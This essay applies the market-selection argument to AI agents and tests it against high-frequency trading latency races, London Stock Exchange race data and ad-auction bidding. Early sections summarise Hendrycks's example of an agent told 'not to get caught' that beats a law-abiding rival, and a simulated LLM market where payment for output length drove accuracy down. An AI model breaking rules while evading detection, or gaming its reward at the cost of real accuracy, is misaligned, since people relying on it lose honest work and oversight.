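# Competition among algorithms in high-frequency trading and ad auctions: do less aggressive programs lose out?

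## How order books and ad auctions work, and the claim they are used to test

The market selection argument, first made in economics, is that competition removes firms that aim for less than the maximum. Writers on AI safety have applied it to AI agents. They argue that a program that seeks as much as it can get will push out one that stops at a limit, and that this will happen quickly because software changes fast. Two markets have long records that can be used to check the claim. One is high-frequency trading (HFT), which is automated trading at very high volume and speed, with small positions that the trading firm usually closes by the end of the day. The other is online advertising auctions, where programs bid to show one advertisement to one person.

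### The selection claim

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Alchian (1950) tried to explain orderly markets without assuming that anyone in a firm can work out the best course of action. He argued that firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their owners intended. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gasoline stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where traffic will continue, though no traveler chose wisely. Alchian wrote that "realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability," and compared competition to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everybody loafs. He also warned that long survival doesn't prove skill, since in a large enough crowd of coin-tossers a few will stay in the game for years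 by luck.

In 1951 Stephen Enke made a stronger claim than Alchian's, arguing that under active competition the only firms left in the long run will be those that have, by luck or skill, almost or completely optimized. For Alchian, a firm with a modest target survives as long as it makes a profit against its actual rivals, but on Enke's account it eventually fails. In 1953 Milton Friedman used reasoning similar to Enke's to defend the assumption that firms maximize profits. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) spells out a mechanism that the early writers left implicit, in which firms that compete with maximizers lose money and then either use up their retained earnings or fail to raise new capital. Formal models have since shown that this works in some economies but not in others.

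*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) is the best-known application of the argument to AI. Natural selection needs variation among individuals, some resemblance between generations, and differences in how fast the variants spread. Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet all three conditions, and that the ones with weaker constraints will spread. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options and some unlawful ones, so it does better whenever breaking the law would give it an advantage. Hendrycks expects the change to be fast because many software generations can pass in minutes. He writes about selfishness and constraint, so applying his argument to bounded aims, meaning goals with a built-in stopping point or limit, takes the further step of arguing that an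 agent that stops at its target also gives up options that an unbounded rival keeps.

Other writers agree that selection acts on AI but dispute where it leads. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI systems for usefulness, which favors submissive and flattering systems over dominant ones. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which selection can favor AI systems that sacrifice some of their own growth to help humans. This is because copies of one system may all fail together, and humans may first restore the systems that have helped them. That advantage goes away if humans cannot tell which systems helped, or if the systems become able to restore themselves.

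Most of this debate is abstract, as Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) complain in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. In their toy market, twenty copies of a language model, differing only in their written instructions, sold answers to arithmetic problems. Altered copies of profitable agents replaced bankrupt ones. When the market fined agents for wrong answers, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. When it charged them for the length of their output instead, accuracy fell to 10%, although nobody had told the agents how the market paid. Selection changed accuracy in opposite directions under the two payment rules, so anyone interpreting the record of a real market has to know its payment rules in some detail.

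Securities trading and ad auctions suit a test because programs respond directly to each other's offers, without a person in between. This should make any effect easier to see because, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), competition with other adaptive agents could strengthen the selection pressures on AI agents. The exchanges also record results trade by trade. They have changed their rules many times, as Aldridge (2026) describes for securities in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, so researchers can compare behavior before and after a change. However, firms own the programs and can rewrite a losing one overnight, so a way of trading may vanish while every competing firm stays in business.

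### One trade in an order book

The standard design for a financial exchange is the continuous limit order book. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, call it the predominant design worldwide, and put the volume that stock exchanges alone execute at over $200 trillion a year. The book is the exchange's list of standing offers to buy and sell. For an invented share, with three trading programs A, B and C, it might look like this:

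| Side | Price | Shares | Owner | Place in the queue at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 102 | 300 | C | First |
| Sell | 101 | 100 | B | Second |
| Sell | 101 | 100 | A | First |
| Buy | 99 | 100 | A | First |
| Buy | 98 | 200 | C | First |

The bid is the highest price at which anyone offers to buy, 99, and the ask is the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell, 101. The spread is the gap between them, 2, and the midpoint, 100, is a rough estimate of what the share is worth. All five orders are passive, meaning they wait in the book for someone else to trade against them. Traders say that such orders "make" liquidity. Program A is acting as a market maker because it quotes prices to both buy and sell.

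Now a pension fund's program sends an order to buy 150 shares immediately. This order is aggressive, meaning that it trades at once against waiting orders and so "takes" liquidity. The exchange fills it by price-time priority, the rule most exchanges use according to *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015). The best price goes first, and among equal prices the earliest arrival goes first. A therefore sells all of its 100 shares at 101, B sells 50, and C, which asked for 102, sells nothing. B could have got ahead of A by arriving sooner or by offering a slightly lower price, such as 100.90.

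Trades take place at the price of the waiting order, even when the incoming order would have accepted a worse price. *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) gives an example with Microsoft shares. The best ask is $24.069, and an order arrives to buy 2,000 shares for at most $24.08. The aggressive part of the order buys the 1,700 shares on offer within that limit, each at the price its seller had posted. The other 300 shares become the passive part, staying in the book as the new best bid at $24.08.

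A's profit depends on who trades next. If another investor wants to sell 100 shares immediately, and A's bid at 99 buys them, A has sold 100 shares at 101 and bought 100 at 99. It has the same number of shares as at the start and 200 more in cash. Measured from the midpoint, each investor paid A 1 per share to trade immediately. Either investor could have waited instead. An order to buy at 99 would have been cheaper for the pension fund, but it would have queued behind A's bid and might not have found a seller. Exchange fees barely change A's profit. Budish and colleagues estimate that US stock exchanges charged each side about $0.0001 per share on average in 2015.

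News makes market making risky. In the book in the table, A offers to sell at 101. If the price of a closely related security jumps, so that the share is now worth 104, A's offer becomes stale, meaning out of date. A's program sends a cancellation, while other programs send orders to buy at 101. The exchange processes these messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. A loses nothing if its cancellation arrives first, but if a rival's order does, the rival buys a share worth 104 for 101 and A loses 3 per share.

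Traders call this sniping, or latency arbitrage. Latency is the time between an event and a program's response reaching the exchange. As Aldridge explains, a public signal makes every market maker's quote stale at the same moment, so B and C have to race as well. A market maker can also cancel its own quote and snipe someone else's in response to the same news. According to *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021), a research summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), conventional order-book data omit failed trades and failed cancellations, so an observer can see who won a race but not who lost. The exchange's own message records include the failed attempts.

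The spread has to pay for these losses. Take a very simple case, in which a share *p* of A's trades are snipes that follow a jump of size *J* in the value of the stock, and the rest are trades with ordinary investors. Write *s* for half the spread. A earns *s* per share on each ordinary trade and loses *J* − *s* on each snipe. It breaks even when

(1 − *p*) × *s* = *p* × (*J* − *s*), which simplifies to *s* = *p* × *J*.

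With jumps of 4, A avoids a loss at quotes of 99 and 101 only if snipes make up no more than a quarter of A's trades. If they make up half, A must quote 98 and 102 to break even, and every ordinary investor pays twice as much to trade immediately. Economists use the term adverse selection for the loss from trading with someone who is better informed or faster. In a standard 1985 model by Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom, dealers know that some customers have better information, and they set the spread to cover the resulting losses.

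### One ad impression

An impression is one showing of an advertisement to one person. Many websites sell impressions one by one, in auctions that begin when someone opens a page.

Suppose a reader opens a recipe site with an empty ad slot beside the text. Code on the page contacts the publisher's selling software, which offers the slot through an ad exchange, the marketplace that runs the auction. The exchange sends bidding programs a bid request, a short message that gives the slot's size, the page's address, the device type and, where privacy rules and the reader's settings allow it, an identifier that links the browser to earlier visits. The bidding programs act for advertisers, and most belong to demand-side platforms, companies that buy ad space for many clients.

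Each program has to estimate how much showing its ad to this reader is worth. Suppose one program bids for a shoe shop that makes $40 on a sale. From past data, it estimates a 0.5% chance that the reader will click on the ad and a 2% chance that a click will lead to a sale. The impression is then worth 0.005 × 0.02 × $40 = $0.004, or $4 per thousand impressions, the unit in which advertisers quote prices. The shop may also have set a daily budget or a maximum cost per sale. A program that bids for an advertiser under such limits is called an autobidder, and it raises or lowers its bids through the day to stay within them.

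The exchange ignores bids that arrive after a deadline, commonly around a tenth of a second after the request. Beating the deadline by more brings no advantage, whereas in an order book the earlier of two equal offers trades first. The exchange drops any bid below the publisher's minimum price and picks the highest of the rest, and the winning ad appears on the page. The next slot or the next reader starts a new auction, perhaps with different bidders.

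Ad exchanges have used both second-price and first-price auctions. If the two highest bids are $4.00 and $3.00, the winner pays the highest losing bid, $3.00, in a second-price auction and its own bid, $4.00, in a first-price auction. A program that bids well under one rule will bid badly under the other.

The economist William Vickrey set out the reasoning for the second-price rule in 1961, and Aldridge summarizes it. If the shoe shop's program bids its full value of $4, it wins whenever the best rival bid is lower, and pays that rival bid. Cutting the bid to $3.50 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between $3.50 and $4, and then the shop misses a profitable impression. Raising the bid to $5 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between $4 and $5, and then the shop pays more than the impression is worth. So in a single auction, no other bid can give the shop a better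 result than its true value, whatever the rivals do. A tight budget complicates this, because money spent on one impression is not available for the next.

Under the first-price rule, a program that bids its full value makes no profit. It has to bid less, which is called bid shading, and how much less depends on how its rivals are likely to bid. Suppose the program's value is $4 and the best rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $5. A bid of *b* dollars wins with probability *b*/5 and leaves a profit of 4 − *b*, so the expected profit is *b* × (4 − *b*)/5. A bid of $4 wins 80% of the auctions and earns nothing. A bid of $3 wins 60% and earns an average of 60 cents per thousand auctions entered. The most profitable bid is $2, which earns 80 cents even though it loses 60% of the auctions.

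## What "aggressive" and "losing share" mean

The shoe shop's program earned most by bidding $2 for impressions worth $4, so a program can bid low and still be maximizing profit. "Aggressive" has at least five meanings in these markets, and a program can be aggressive in one sense and mild in another. Evidence that one kind of aggressiveness is profitable doesn't show that another kind will spread, so each kind needs its own measure.

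### Five senses of "aggressive"

On exchanges, "aggressive" usually means taking liquidity, and the natural measure is the share of a firm's volume that it trades this way. In *Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading*, Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko (2014) calculated this share for 85 HFT firms in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 stock index, using a marker that the exchange attaches to each trade. They labeled 18 firms Aggressive (above 60%), 28 Passive (below 20%) and the other 39 Mixed. The labels are approximate, since even the Passive firms took liquidity in about 12% of the contracts they traded in August 2010.

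A firm can also be aggressive by spending heavily on speed, such as on faster links, specialized hardware, and server space beside the exchange's own machines. Few firms publish these costs, so researchers measure speed instead. In a later paper with almost the same title, Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017) studied 16 HFT firms in Swedish shares. They timed the gap between a fill of a firm's passive order and the firm's next aggressive trade in the same share on the same exchange. They took the fastest thousandth of these gaps as the firm's latency and ranked the firms by it. The ranks don't measure absolute speed, since they stay the same if every firm halves its latency. The timing method also misses firms that never take liquidity, so the researchers counted how often each firm was first to post an order at an empty price level. Only about half the firms reacted at close to the fastest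 speeds. High spending doesn't mark a firm as a sniper, because firms also have to buy speed to protect their own quotes, as Aldridge points out.

In ad auctions, aggressive often means bidding high. Many autobidders use uniform bidding, which *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026) defines as multiplying the true value of every impression by one number and bidding the result. That multiplier is a convenient measure of aggressiveness, and a bid of $2 on a value of $4 has a multiplier of 0.5. However, a low multiplier may only mean that the budget is tight. According to *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by Google researchers Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), a profit-maximizing program with a budget does best in second-price auctions by bidding its value divided by 1 + *a*, where *a* is zero if the budget is ample and grows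 as the budget tightens. In an order book, the nearest equivalent to bidding high is quoting close to the midpoint. An offer to sell at 100.90 is more aggressive in price than one at 101, though both are passive orders.

The sense of "aggressive" that matters most for the selection claim is having an aim with no stopping point. The program's written objective is the best evidence of this, but outsiders rarely see it. They can still check whether the program takes another profitable trade after reaching its supposed limit, which would show that the limit was not a stopping point. A firm can also have an unbounded aim even if every program it runs is bounded, because it can start a new program each time an old one reaches its limit.

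Finally, some programs are aggressive because they use techniques at the edge of the rules. Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko mention exploiting delays in public updates of the order book and "pinging," which means sending small orders to discover what other traders intend. To measure this kind of aggressiveness, a researcher has to list the contested techniques in advance and count the orders that use them. The list has to specify an exchange and a date, because rules differ between exchanges and change over time. Hendrycks's imagined agent, which is told not to get caught, is aggressive in this sense even if it never bids high or takes liquidity.

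### Three hard cases

A firm that posts only passive orders has an aggressive-volume ratio of zero, but its aim is still unbounded if it wants every possible penny. Such a firm probably spends heavily on speed, both to get to the front of the queue and to cancel stale quotes in time. If firms like this drove out the snipers, a study that sorted firms by liquidity taking would show that the aggressive side had lost, even though no firm with a bounded aim had gained anything.

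A sniper might never hold more than 100 contracts at once. Such limits are common, and Baron and colleagues found that HFT firms in the E-mini generally kept to sharp maximum positions, sometimes of exactly 100 or 200 contracts. But the limit doesn't cap the sniper's daily profit, because it can buy 100 contracts, sell them seconds later and start again. A sniper with a bounded aim would switch itself off after earning, say, $10,000.

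In the form that Aggarwal and colleagues describe, an autobidder with a target cost tries to get as many sales as it can while keeping the average cost per sale at or below the target. That goal doesn't include a number of sales at which the program should stop, whereas a program with a budget stops bidding once it has spent the money.

The target can even make the program bid higher than a profit maximizer. Suppose the shoe shop sets its target at $40 per sale, its whole margin, and two batches of a thousand impressions are sold in second-price auctions. Each batch is worth $4, and the best rival bids are $1 and $6. A profit maximizer buys only the first batch and makes $3. The target-cost program pays $7 for both and makes $1, because its average cost of $35 per sale is still within the target. In a first-price auction, *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) proves that the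 best multiplier for a target-cost program without a budget is 1. With the rival bids assumed earlier, such a program would win twice as many auctions as the profit maximizer and make no profit.

### What programs have a share of

The target-cost program leads in volume but trails in profit, so whether it is "winning" depends on which share is measured. Volume is the easiest to count, but a program can trade a lot and still lose money.

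Revenue is closer to what selection is supposed to act on. Baron and colleagues calculated it as the cash a firm received from selling, minus the cash it paid for buying, plus the closing value of anything it still held. They could not observe spending on computers, staff and risk management, so their figures left it out. A firm that spent all its revenue on speed would still look successful. In the 2017 study, they partly addressed this by checking the regulatory filings of five large HFT firms, and found no sign that firms with higher revenue had higher operating costs.

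A third measure is the share of races won. Public feeds don't show who lost, as *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) notes of the feed from CME, the Chicago exchange that runs the E-mini. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) could count losers only because they obtained the London Stock Exchange's message records under a legal power. Wins alone can mislead because a firm that enters more races will usually win more and lose more. In London, the top three firms had about 55% of the wins and about 66% of the losses.

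Maximizing profit can make a firm less likely to survive. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, modeled an entrepreneur who raises money for a risky business and pays dividends out of its earnings. An owner who maximizes expected dividends, with later ones counting for less, is certain to go bankrupt eventually, because paying out cash leaves too little in reserve for a long run of losses. Owners with other policies can make a profit on average and still have some chance of lasting forever. After a long time, practically all the surviving firms in the model are ones that did not maximize profit. A researcher who counted survivors would therefore conclude that maximizers are unfit, even though they have the highest expected dividends.

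Survival figures also depend on what counts as a firm. In the E-mini data each trading account is a separate "firm," so an owner who closes one account and opens another appears as an exit and an entry.

### How share moves

A strategy that earns more can gain share because its owner reinvests the profits or attracts outside capital, because rivals copy it, or because firms using other strategies close. Firms can also rewrite their own programs, so a strategy can lose share even when no firm does. Suppose ten firms trade equal volumes, five by posting orders and five by taking liquidity. If three of the posting firms switch to taking liquidity and every firm's volume stays the same, posting firms fall from 50% to 20% of the group's volume, but each firm still has 10%.

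How firms fund their growth affects which ones survive. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, found that if firms can grow only out of retained earnings, profit maximizers drive out equally patient rivals under fairly general conditions. That result can fail when there is a capital market, because some investors may be wrong about which firms are profitable and keep funding the less profitable ones. In some of the paper's examples, those investors get richer.

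Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, examined about 36,000 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, the UK and the US. They found that improvement within firms contributed more to productivity growth than the shift of market share toward more productive firms. If trading firms behave similarly, a count of bankruptcies will miss most of the strategies that disappear.

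A firm that has given up profit can even gain market share. Schaffer showed in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm with market power may hurt its profit-maximizing rivals more than it hurts itself, making it more likely than they are to survive.

### Measuring the speed of selection

Biologists describe shares that change through unequal growth with the replicator equation. For a type with share *x* and growth rate *f*, in a population whose average growth rate is *F*, it is

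d*x*/d*t* = *x* × (*f* − *F*).

The left side is the speed at which the share changes. It is positive when the type grows faster than average. With two types, A and B, researchers can compare the speed of selection across markets by calculating a yearly rate:

*s* = change in ln(share of A / share of B) ÷ years.

This *s* is unrelated to the half-spread in the earlier formula. In an invented market, liquidity takers start with 20% of the volume and market makers with 80%, and two years later the split is 30% to 70%. The ratio of takers to makers has risen from 0.25 to 0.43 and its logarithm by 0.54, so *s* is 0.27 per year. At that rate, the takers would pass 50% a little over five years after the start but would need about 22 years to reach 99%. Whether competition removes mild programs "quickly" therefore depends on the size of *s*.

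The logarithm is needed because a constant advantage doesn't move the share by the same number of points each year. Chevin (2010) explains in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* that a constant *s* gives a logistic path, which is slow while a type is rare, fastest at one half and slow again near the end. A rise from 1% to 2% in one year means an *s* of 0.70, while a rise from 50% to 51% means only 0.04. Chevin also recommends measuring time in generations when comparing species. That would be hard for trading software, which a firm might revise every week or leave alone for a year, so calendar years are the safer unit.

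Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) show in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"* that the equation can predict the wrong winner when the types also grow at different rates for reasons outside the contest. In their model, a strategy that loses to its rival can survive if its users grow fast enough for those other reasons. Similarly, a trading firm could use profits from another business to keep a losing program running.

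### Strategies that pay only while they are rare

The advantage may also depend on how common a strategy is, which biologists call frequency dependence. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the standard example, the Hawk–Dove game, in 1973. Two animals meet over a prize worth *b*. Two Doves share it. A Dove gives way to a Hawk, which takes the whole prize. Two Hawks fight, and each gets (*b* − *c*)/2 on average, where *c*, the harm from injury, is greater than *b*. Hawks do worse as they become more common, so their share settles at *b*/*c*. With a prize of 2 and an injury harm of 8, Hawks gain share until they make up a quarter of the population and lose share above that.

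Similarly, more sniping widens the spread in the order book described earlier, so each snipe earns less. With price jumps of 4, each snipe earns 3 if snipes are a quarter of a market maker's trades, 2 if they are half, and 1 if they are three quarters. Aquilina and colleagues describe a model in which the spread settles where a fast firm does equally well by posting quotes and by sniping them, so neither activity drives out the other.

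For this reason, a high *s* for a rare strategy is little help in predicting its eventual share. Blume and Easley credit the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter with the general point that the ranking of decision rules by profit can change as the market changes.

### The argument in five premises

To conclude that competition soon removes less aggressive programs, one needs all of the following premises to hold for the same sense of "aggressive."

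1. **Programs differ lastingly in aggressiveness.** Firms that changed type from month to month would count against this. So would firms that all moved to one type together, since no differences would remain for selection to act on. Most HFT firms in the E-mini kept either to taking or to posting for two years, which supports the premise for liquidity taking. It tells us nothing about whether their aims had stopping points.

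2. **The more aggressive programs earn more.** Equal or lower earnings after costs would count against this. If the advantage shrinks to nothing as the aggressive type spreads, the premise holds only for a while, and the likely result is a stable mixture.

3. **Higher earnings turn quickly into share.** The observation to look for is a type that earns more for years while *s* stays near zero. Outside finance the link from success to growth is often weak. Dosi and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that differences in productivity explained only 3% to 5% of the variation in growth among French and Italian manufacturers. Among new US firms, Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri found that relative profitability had no significant effect on survival, although productivity did. Trading firms might respond faster because they need no factories. The deposit on 100 E-mini contracts was about $560,000 in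 August 2010. But more capital doesn't help if there are no more good trades to make. Benos and Sagade found that in UK shares the information in aggressive HFT firms' trades declined as their aggressive volume grew, and concluded that trading on news is hard to scale up.

4. **The advantage comes from the aim itself.** An aggressive program may win because its owner is faster or richer. The cleanest test gives programs with different aims the same speed, capital and data. If the unbounded program then does no better, the premise fails. In real markets, researchers can compare equally fast firms, or follow firms whose speed changed while their aims presumably did not. Baron, Brogaard and colleagues did the latter with two upgrades to the Stockholm exchange's server connections.

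5. **Market rules cannot remove the advantage.** Here the evidence against would be a rule change after which the same firms compete and the aggressive ones no longer gain. Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market shows how strongly a payment rule can redirect selection, though its agents differed in their instructions rather than in any measured aggressiveness. In a real market the test has to run long enough for firms to adapt, because they may recover the advantage with a new technique or on another exchange.

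## The latency race and who wins it

The standard economic model of sniping implies that a fast firm earns as much from posting quotes as from sniping, and that a slow firm that posts quotes breaks even. This conflicts with premise 2, which holds that more aggressive programs earn more, so snipers should out-earn firms that post quotes. Message records from the London Stock Exchange in 2015 show snipers, quoting firms and slower participants all trading in the same races.

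### Why sniping and quoting can pay the same

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed the race on the order book processing messages one at a time. Even if several firms with identical technology see the same news at the same instant, the exchange has to put one of them first, and that firm makes a profit. A typical piece of news is a jump in the price of S&P 500 futures in Chicago, which makes quotes stale in every fund that tracks the index. They estimated that the race to exploit price gaps between those futures and a matching fund was worth about $75 million a year. They proposed holding frequent batch auctions instead, for example every tenth of a second.

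Suppose *N* firms are equally fast. One of them, the provider, posts quotes and earns *R* in spread income between one piece of public news and the next. When news arrives, the provider's quote becomes stale, and trading against it is worth *L*. The provider sends a cancellation while the other *N* − 1 firms try to snipe the quote. Each firm's message has a 1/*N* chance of arriving first.

A sniper therefore earns *L*/*N* on average. The provider keeps its spread income, *R*, but loses *L* whenever a sniper wins, so it earns *R* − *L*(*N* − 1)/*N* on average. This equals *R* − *L* + *L*/*N*, so the provider and a sniper earn the same amount exactly when *R* = *L*.

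Competition pushes the spread toward that point. If *R* is larger than *L*, quoting pays better than sniping, so snipers post slightly better prices and the spread narrows. The narrower spread lowers *R* and raises *L*, since a sniper now gets a better price too. If *R* is smaller than *L*, firms prefer to snipe, and the spread widens until someone is willing to quote.

A slow provider never cancels in time. It loses *L* at every piece of news and earns *R* − *L*, which is zero when *R* = *L*. This is the break-even condition from the order-book example. With *R* and *L* both at 100 and five fast firms, the average results are:

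| Firm | Spread income | Gain or loss from races | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast provider | 100 | −80 | 20 |
| Fast sniper | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Slow provider | 100 | −100 | 0 |

The condition *R* = *L* doesn't depend on how many fast firms there are. Ten of them would earn 10 each, so together they would still make 100, which comes from the investors who pay the spread.

Among equally fast firms, then, selection on profit would not favor sniping over quoting. Slow passive firms can also stay in the market, although they earn zero profit. Alchian's test for survival was a positive profit, so they are a borderline case.

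The fast firms may not do much better once they have paid for their equipment. Aldridge describes the speed race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best move leaves all of them worse off. Suppose that a faster link costs 20 in the example above. If none of the five firms buys it, each earns 20. If one firm buys it alone, that firm wins every race and makes 80 after paying for the link, while the other four make nothing. So all five buy it, their chances are equal again, and the cost uses up their whole profit. Firms that quote and firms that snipe both face this pressure to be fast. The model shows nothing about bounded aims, because every firm in it wants as much profit as it can get.

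### What the result depends on

Whether slow providers survive in the model depends on how equilibrium is defined. In the 2015 version, fast firms post all the quotes and slow firms have no role, because a fast firm can offer a very slightly better price than a slow provider, collect almost all the spread income, and still snipe the slow provider's quote if news arrives. In an appendix to their London study, Aquilina and colleagues show that slow providers can survive under a definition of equilibrium from a later model by Budish, Lee and Shim. Under that definition, undercutting a rival counts as profitable only if it remains profitable after the rival responds. The slow provider would respond by withdrawing its quote, so the fast firm could no longer snipe it. In a real market, a slow firm might not withdraw in time.

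The firms may also differ in speed. If the fast provider's cancellation arrives first only 10% of the time instead of 20%, it earns 100 − 90 = 10 by quoting, but could earn 20 as one of five snipers of a slow firm's quote. The fast firms would then all prefer to snipe. Slow firms would still break even at the same spread, so they could end up posting all the quotes.

Exchanges set a minimum price step, called a tick, which can keep the spread wider than the break-even level. Quoting is then more profitable than sniping. Firms can't undercut each other by less than a tick, so they compete to be first in the queue, which again rewards speed.

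Traders with private information are less of a problem for the argument, because fast and slow providers lose equally to them and the comparison between quoting and sniping doesn't change. Noisy news matters more to individual races. In the basic model, the news reveals exactly what the security is worth, but in about a fifth of the London races, the winner had lost money one second later.

A firm that earns zero before paying rent and salaries will close. But not everyone who posts passive orders is trying to profit from the spread. A pension fund's program may post an offer to buy because the fund wants the shares, and it can keep doing so at zero profit or even a small loss.

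### Finding races in the London records

To find out how often races happen, Aquilina and colleagues searched the exchange's message records for failed orders and failed cancellations. Most snipers use immediate-or-cancel orders, which the exchange discards if they cannot trade at once, so a discarded order is a sign that a sniper was too late. When a market maker tries to cancel a quote too late, the exchange sends a reply refusing the cancellation.

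The records covered about 2.2 billion messages over nine weeks, from August to October 2015, for the 350 largest companies on the exchange. A single clock recorded the time each message reached the outer edge of the exchange's network, the last point at which a firm's own equipment could affect the timing.

The researchers counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same stock, at the same price and on the same side of the book, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. At least one also had to be trying to trade rather than cancel an order. The messages had to arrive so close together that the second participant could not have been reacting to the first. The researchers set this window by adding the exchange's response time to the first message, typically about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second), to the fastest reaction by any trader, 29 microseconds. They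 capped the total at 500 microseconds.

By this definition, the average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Stocks of the next 250 companies averaged 70 a day. The most common winning margin was between 5 and 10 microseconds, and the median was 46 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the losing message had reached the edge of the network first, but small random delays inside the exchange changed the order.

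For the average FTSE 100 stock, a day's races lasted 0.043 seconds in total but accounted for about 22% of trading volume. Coincidence explains almost none of these races, because if messages had arrived at random at their average rate, two relevant ones would have fallen within 500 microseconds of each other fewer than four times a day per stock.

The count probably leaves out some races. A firm that sees it is too late may not bother to send a message, and a moderately fast firm may send one after the window has closed. Races made up 44% of volume when the researchers widened the window to 3 milliseconds, and 10% when they set it to 50 microseconds.

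### Who won, and whose quotes they took

The top three firms won about 55% of the races in FTSE 100 stocks, and the top six won 82%. The top six also had more than 80% of the losses. The most successful firm won 21% of all races and lost 18%, while the next won 18% and lost 27%. This looks something like the model's lottery among equally fast firms, with other firms rarely in contention. But the six firms' records differ, which suggests that they weren't all equally fast or that some entered races they were less likely to win.

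In *Addendum to Occasional Paper 50*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2020) published further results in response to comments from academics and industry on the first version of their study. They found that an aggressive order won about 90% of races and a cancellation won the other 10%. The top six firms traded in two styles. Four mainly sniped, taking about five times as much liquidity in races as they provided. The other two were balanced, taking about two shares for every three they provided. All other participants together provided 58% of the liquidity taken in races but took only about 20% of it.

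The table divides the trading volume in races by who sent the aggressive order and who owned the quote. The figures are percentages of all race volume.

| Sender of the aggressive order | Quote owned by the four snipers | Quote owned by the two balanced firms | Quote owned by anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four snipers | 5.7 | 17.2 | 34.3 |
| The two balanced firms | 2.5 | 6.4 | 13.3 |
| Anyone else | 3.2 | 7.4 | 10.1 |

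The largest share of race volume, about a third, came from the four snipers taking quotes posted by participants outside the top six. Fast firms also had their quotes taken. The balanced firms had posted 31% of the volume taken in races, and the four snipers took more than half of that.

Fast firms were much more likely to try to cancel their stale quotes. When a race involved their own quotes, the top six sent a cancellation within the race window 35% of the time, compared with under 8% for everyone else. Within the top six, the four snipers tried to cancel more often (45%) than the balanced firms did (31%). The researchers' best guess is that most providers realize a quote is stale only after the exchange has told them that it has traded. The average loss was also small enough for a firm to accept as a cost of doing business.

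When snipers took their quotes, fast and slow firms lost similar amounts. Aquilina and colleagues measured how much of the spread liquidity providers kept after accounting for price changes in the ten seconds after a trade. In races, the top six firms lost 1.70 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value traded, and everyone else lost 1.93. The four snipers lost 1.49 on their own quotes, and the balanced firms lost 1.78. Outside races, the top six gained 0.35 basis points and the rest gained 0.15.

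Across all their passive trades, the top six firms lost 0.09 basis points and the rest lost 0.30. Slower providers were therefore slightly below break-even, fairly close to the model's prediction. These figures value each trade at the market price ten seconds later, so they are only a guide to what the firms earned. A firm might have closed its position on another exchange, where the researchers could not see it.

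The most useful finding on the selection claim is that the fastest firms had at least two styles, and that slower participants still supplied most of the liquidity in races. That is what one would expect if sniping and quoting were about equally profitable, but it doesn't prove that they were. Testing the indifference result directly would require each firm's total profit from both activities. Nine weeks of data also can't show whether the snipers were gaining share, so they can't be used to calculate a speed of selection.

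It is also unclear who the slower participants were. Some may have been investors' programs, which post orders for reasons other than earning the spread. About 12% of races came within 100 microseconds after someone posted a better price on the side of the book that the racers then hit. In those races, participants outside the top six provided about 71% of the liquidity. This fits a theory by Sida Li, Xin Wang and Mao Ye, in which investors' programs post attractive prices to save on trading costs and fast firms race to accept them. If many of the slower participants were investors' programs, we can infer little from their presence about whether slow market-making firms can survive.

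### What the races cost, and the claim that they are a myth

The writer Michael Lewis claimed in his 2014 book *Flash Boys* that latency arbitrage was widespread and the market was rigged. In 2016 Bill Harts, who ran a lobbying group for high-frequency traders called the Modern Markets Initiative, said that "widespread latency arbitrage is a myth." At the time, researchers had measured only particular kinds of arbitrage, and nobody could say how much latency arbitrage as a whole was worth.

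Aquilina and colleagues estimated that the average race was worth about half a tick per share, or roughly £2 per race, and that profits across all 350 stocks came to about £132,000 a day. Dividing those profits by the total value traded gives a "latency arbitrage tax" of 0.42 basis points, or 42 pence on a £10,000 trade.

The researchers estimated that investors would save about 17% of the cost of trading immediately if sniping disappeared. They divided race profits, which were 0.53 basis points of non-race volume, by the spread that traders paid outside races, which was a little over 3 basis points measured from the midpoint. They put race profits for the whole UK market at about £60 million a year.

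They concluded that each side was partly right. The cost is too small for households to worry about in their savings, which supports Harts. But races accounted for over a fifth of trading volume and noticeably raised costs for large investors, and a handful of firms won most of the races. The London records contradict Harts on whether races happen often, at least for large UK companies in 2015.

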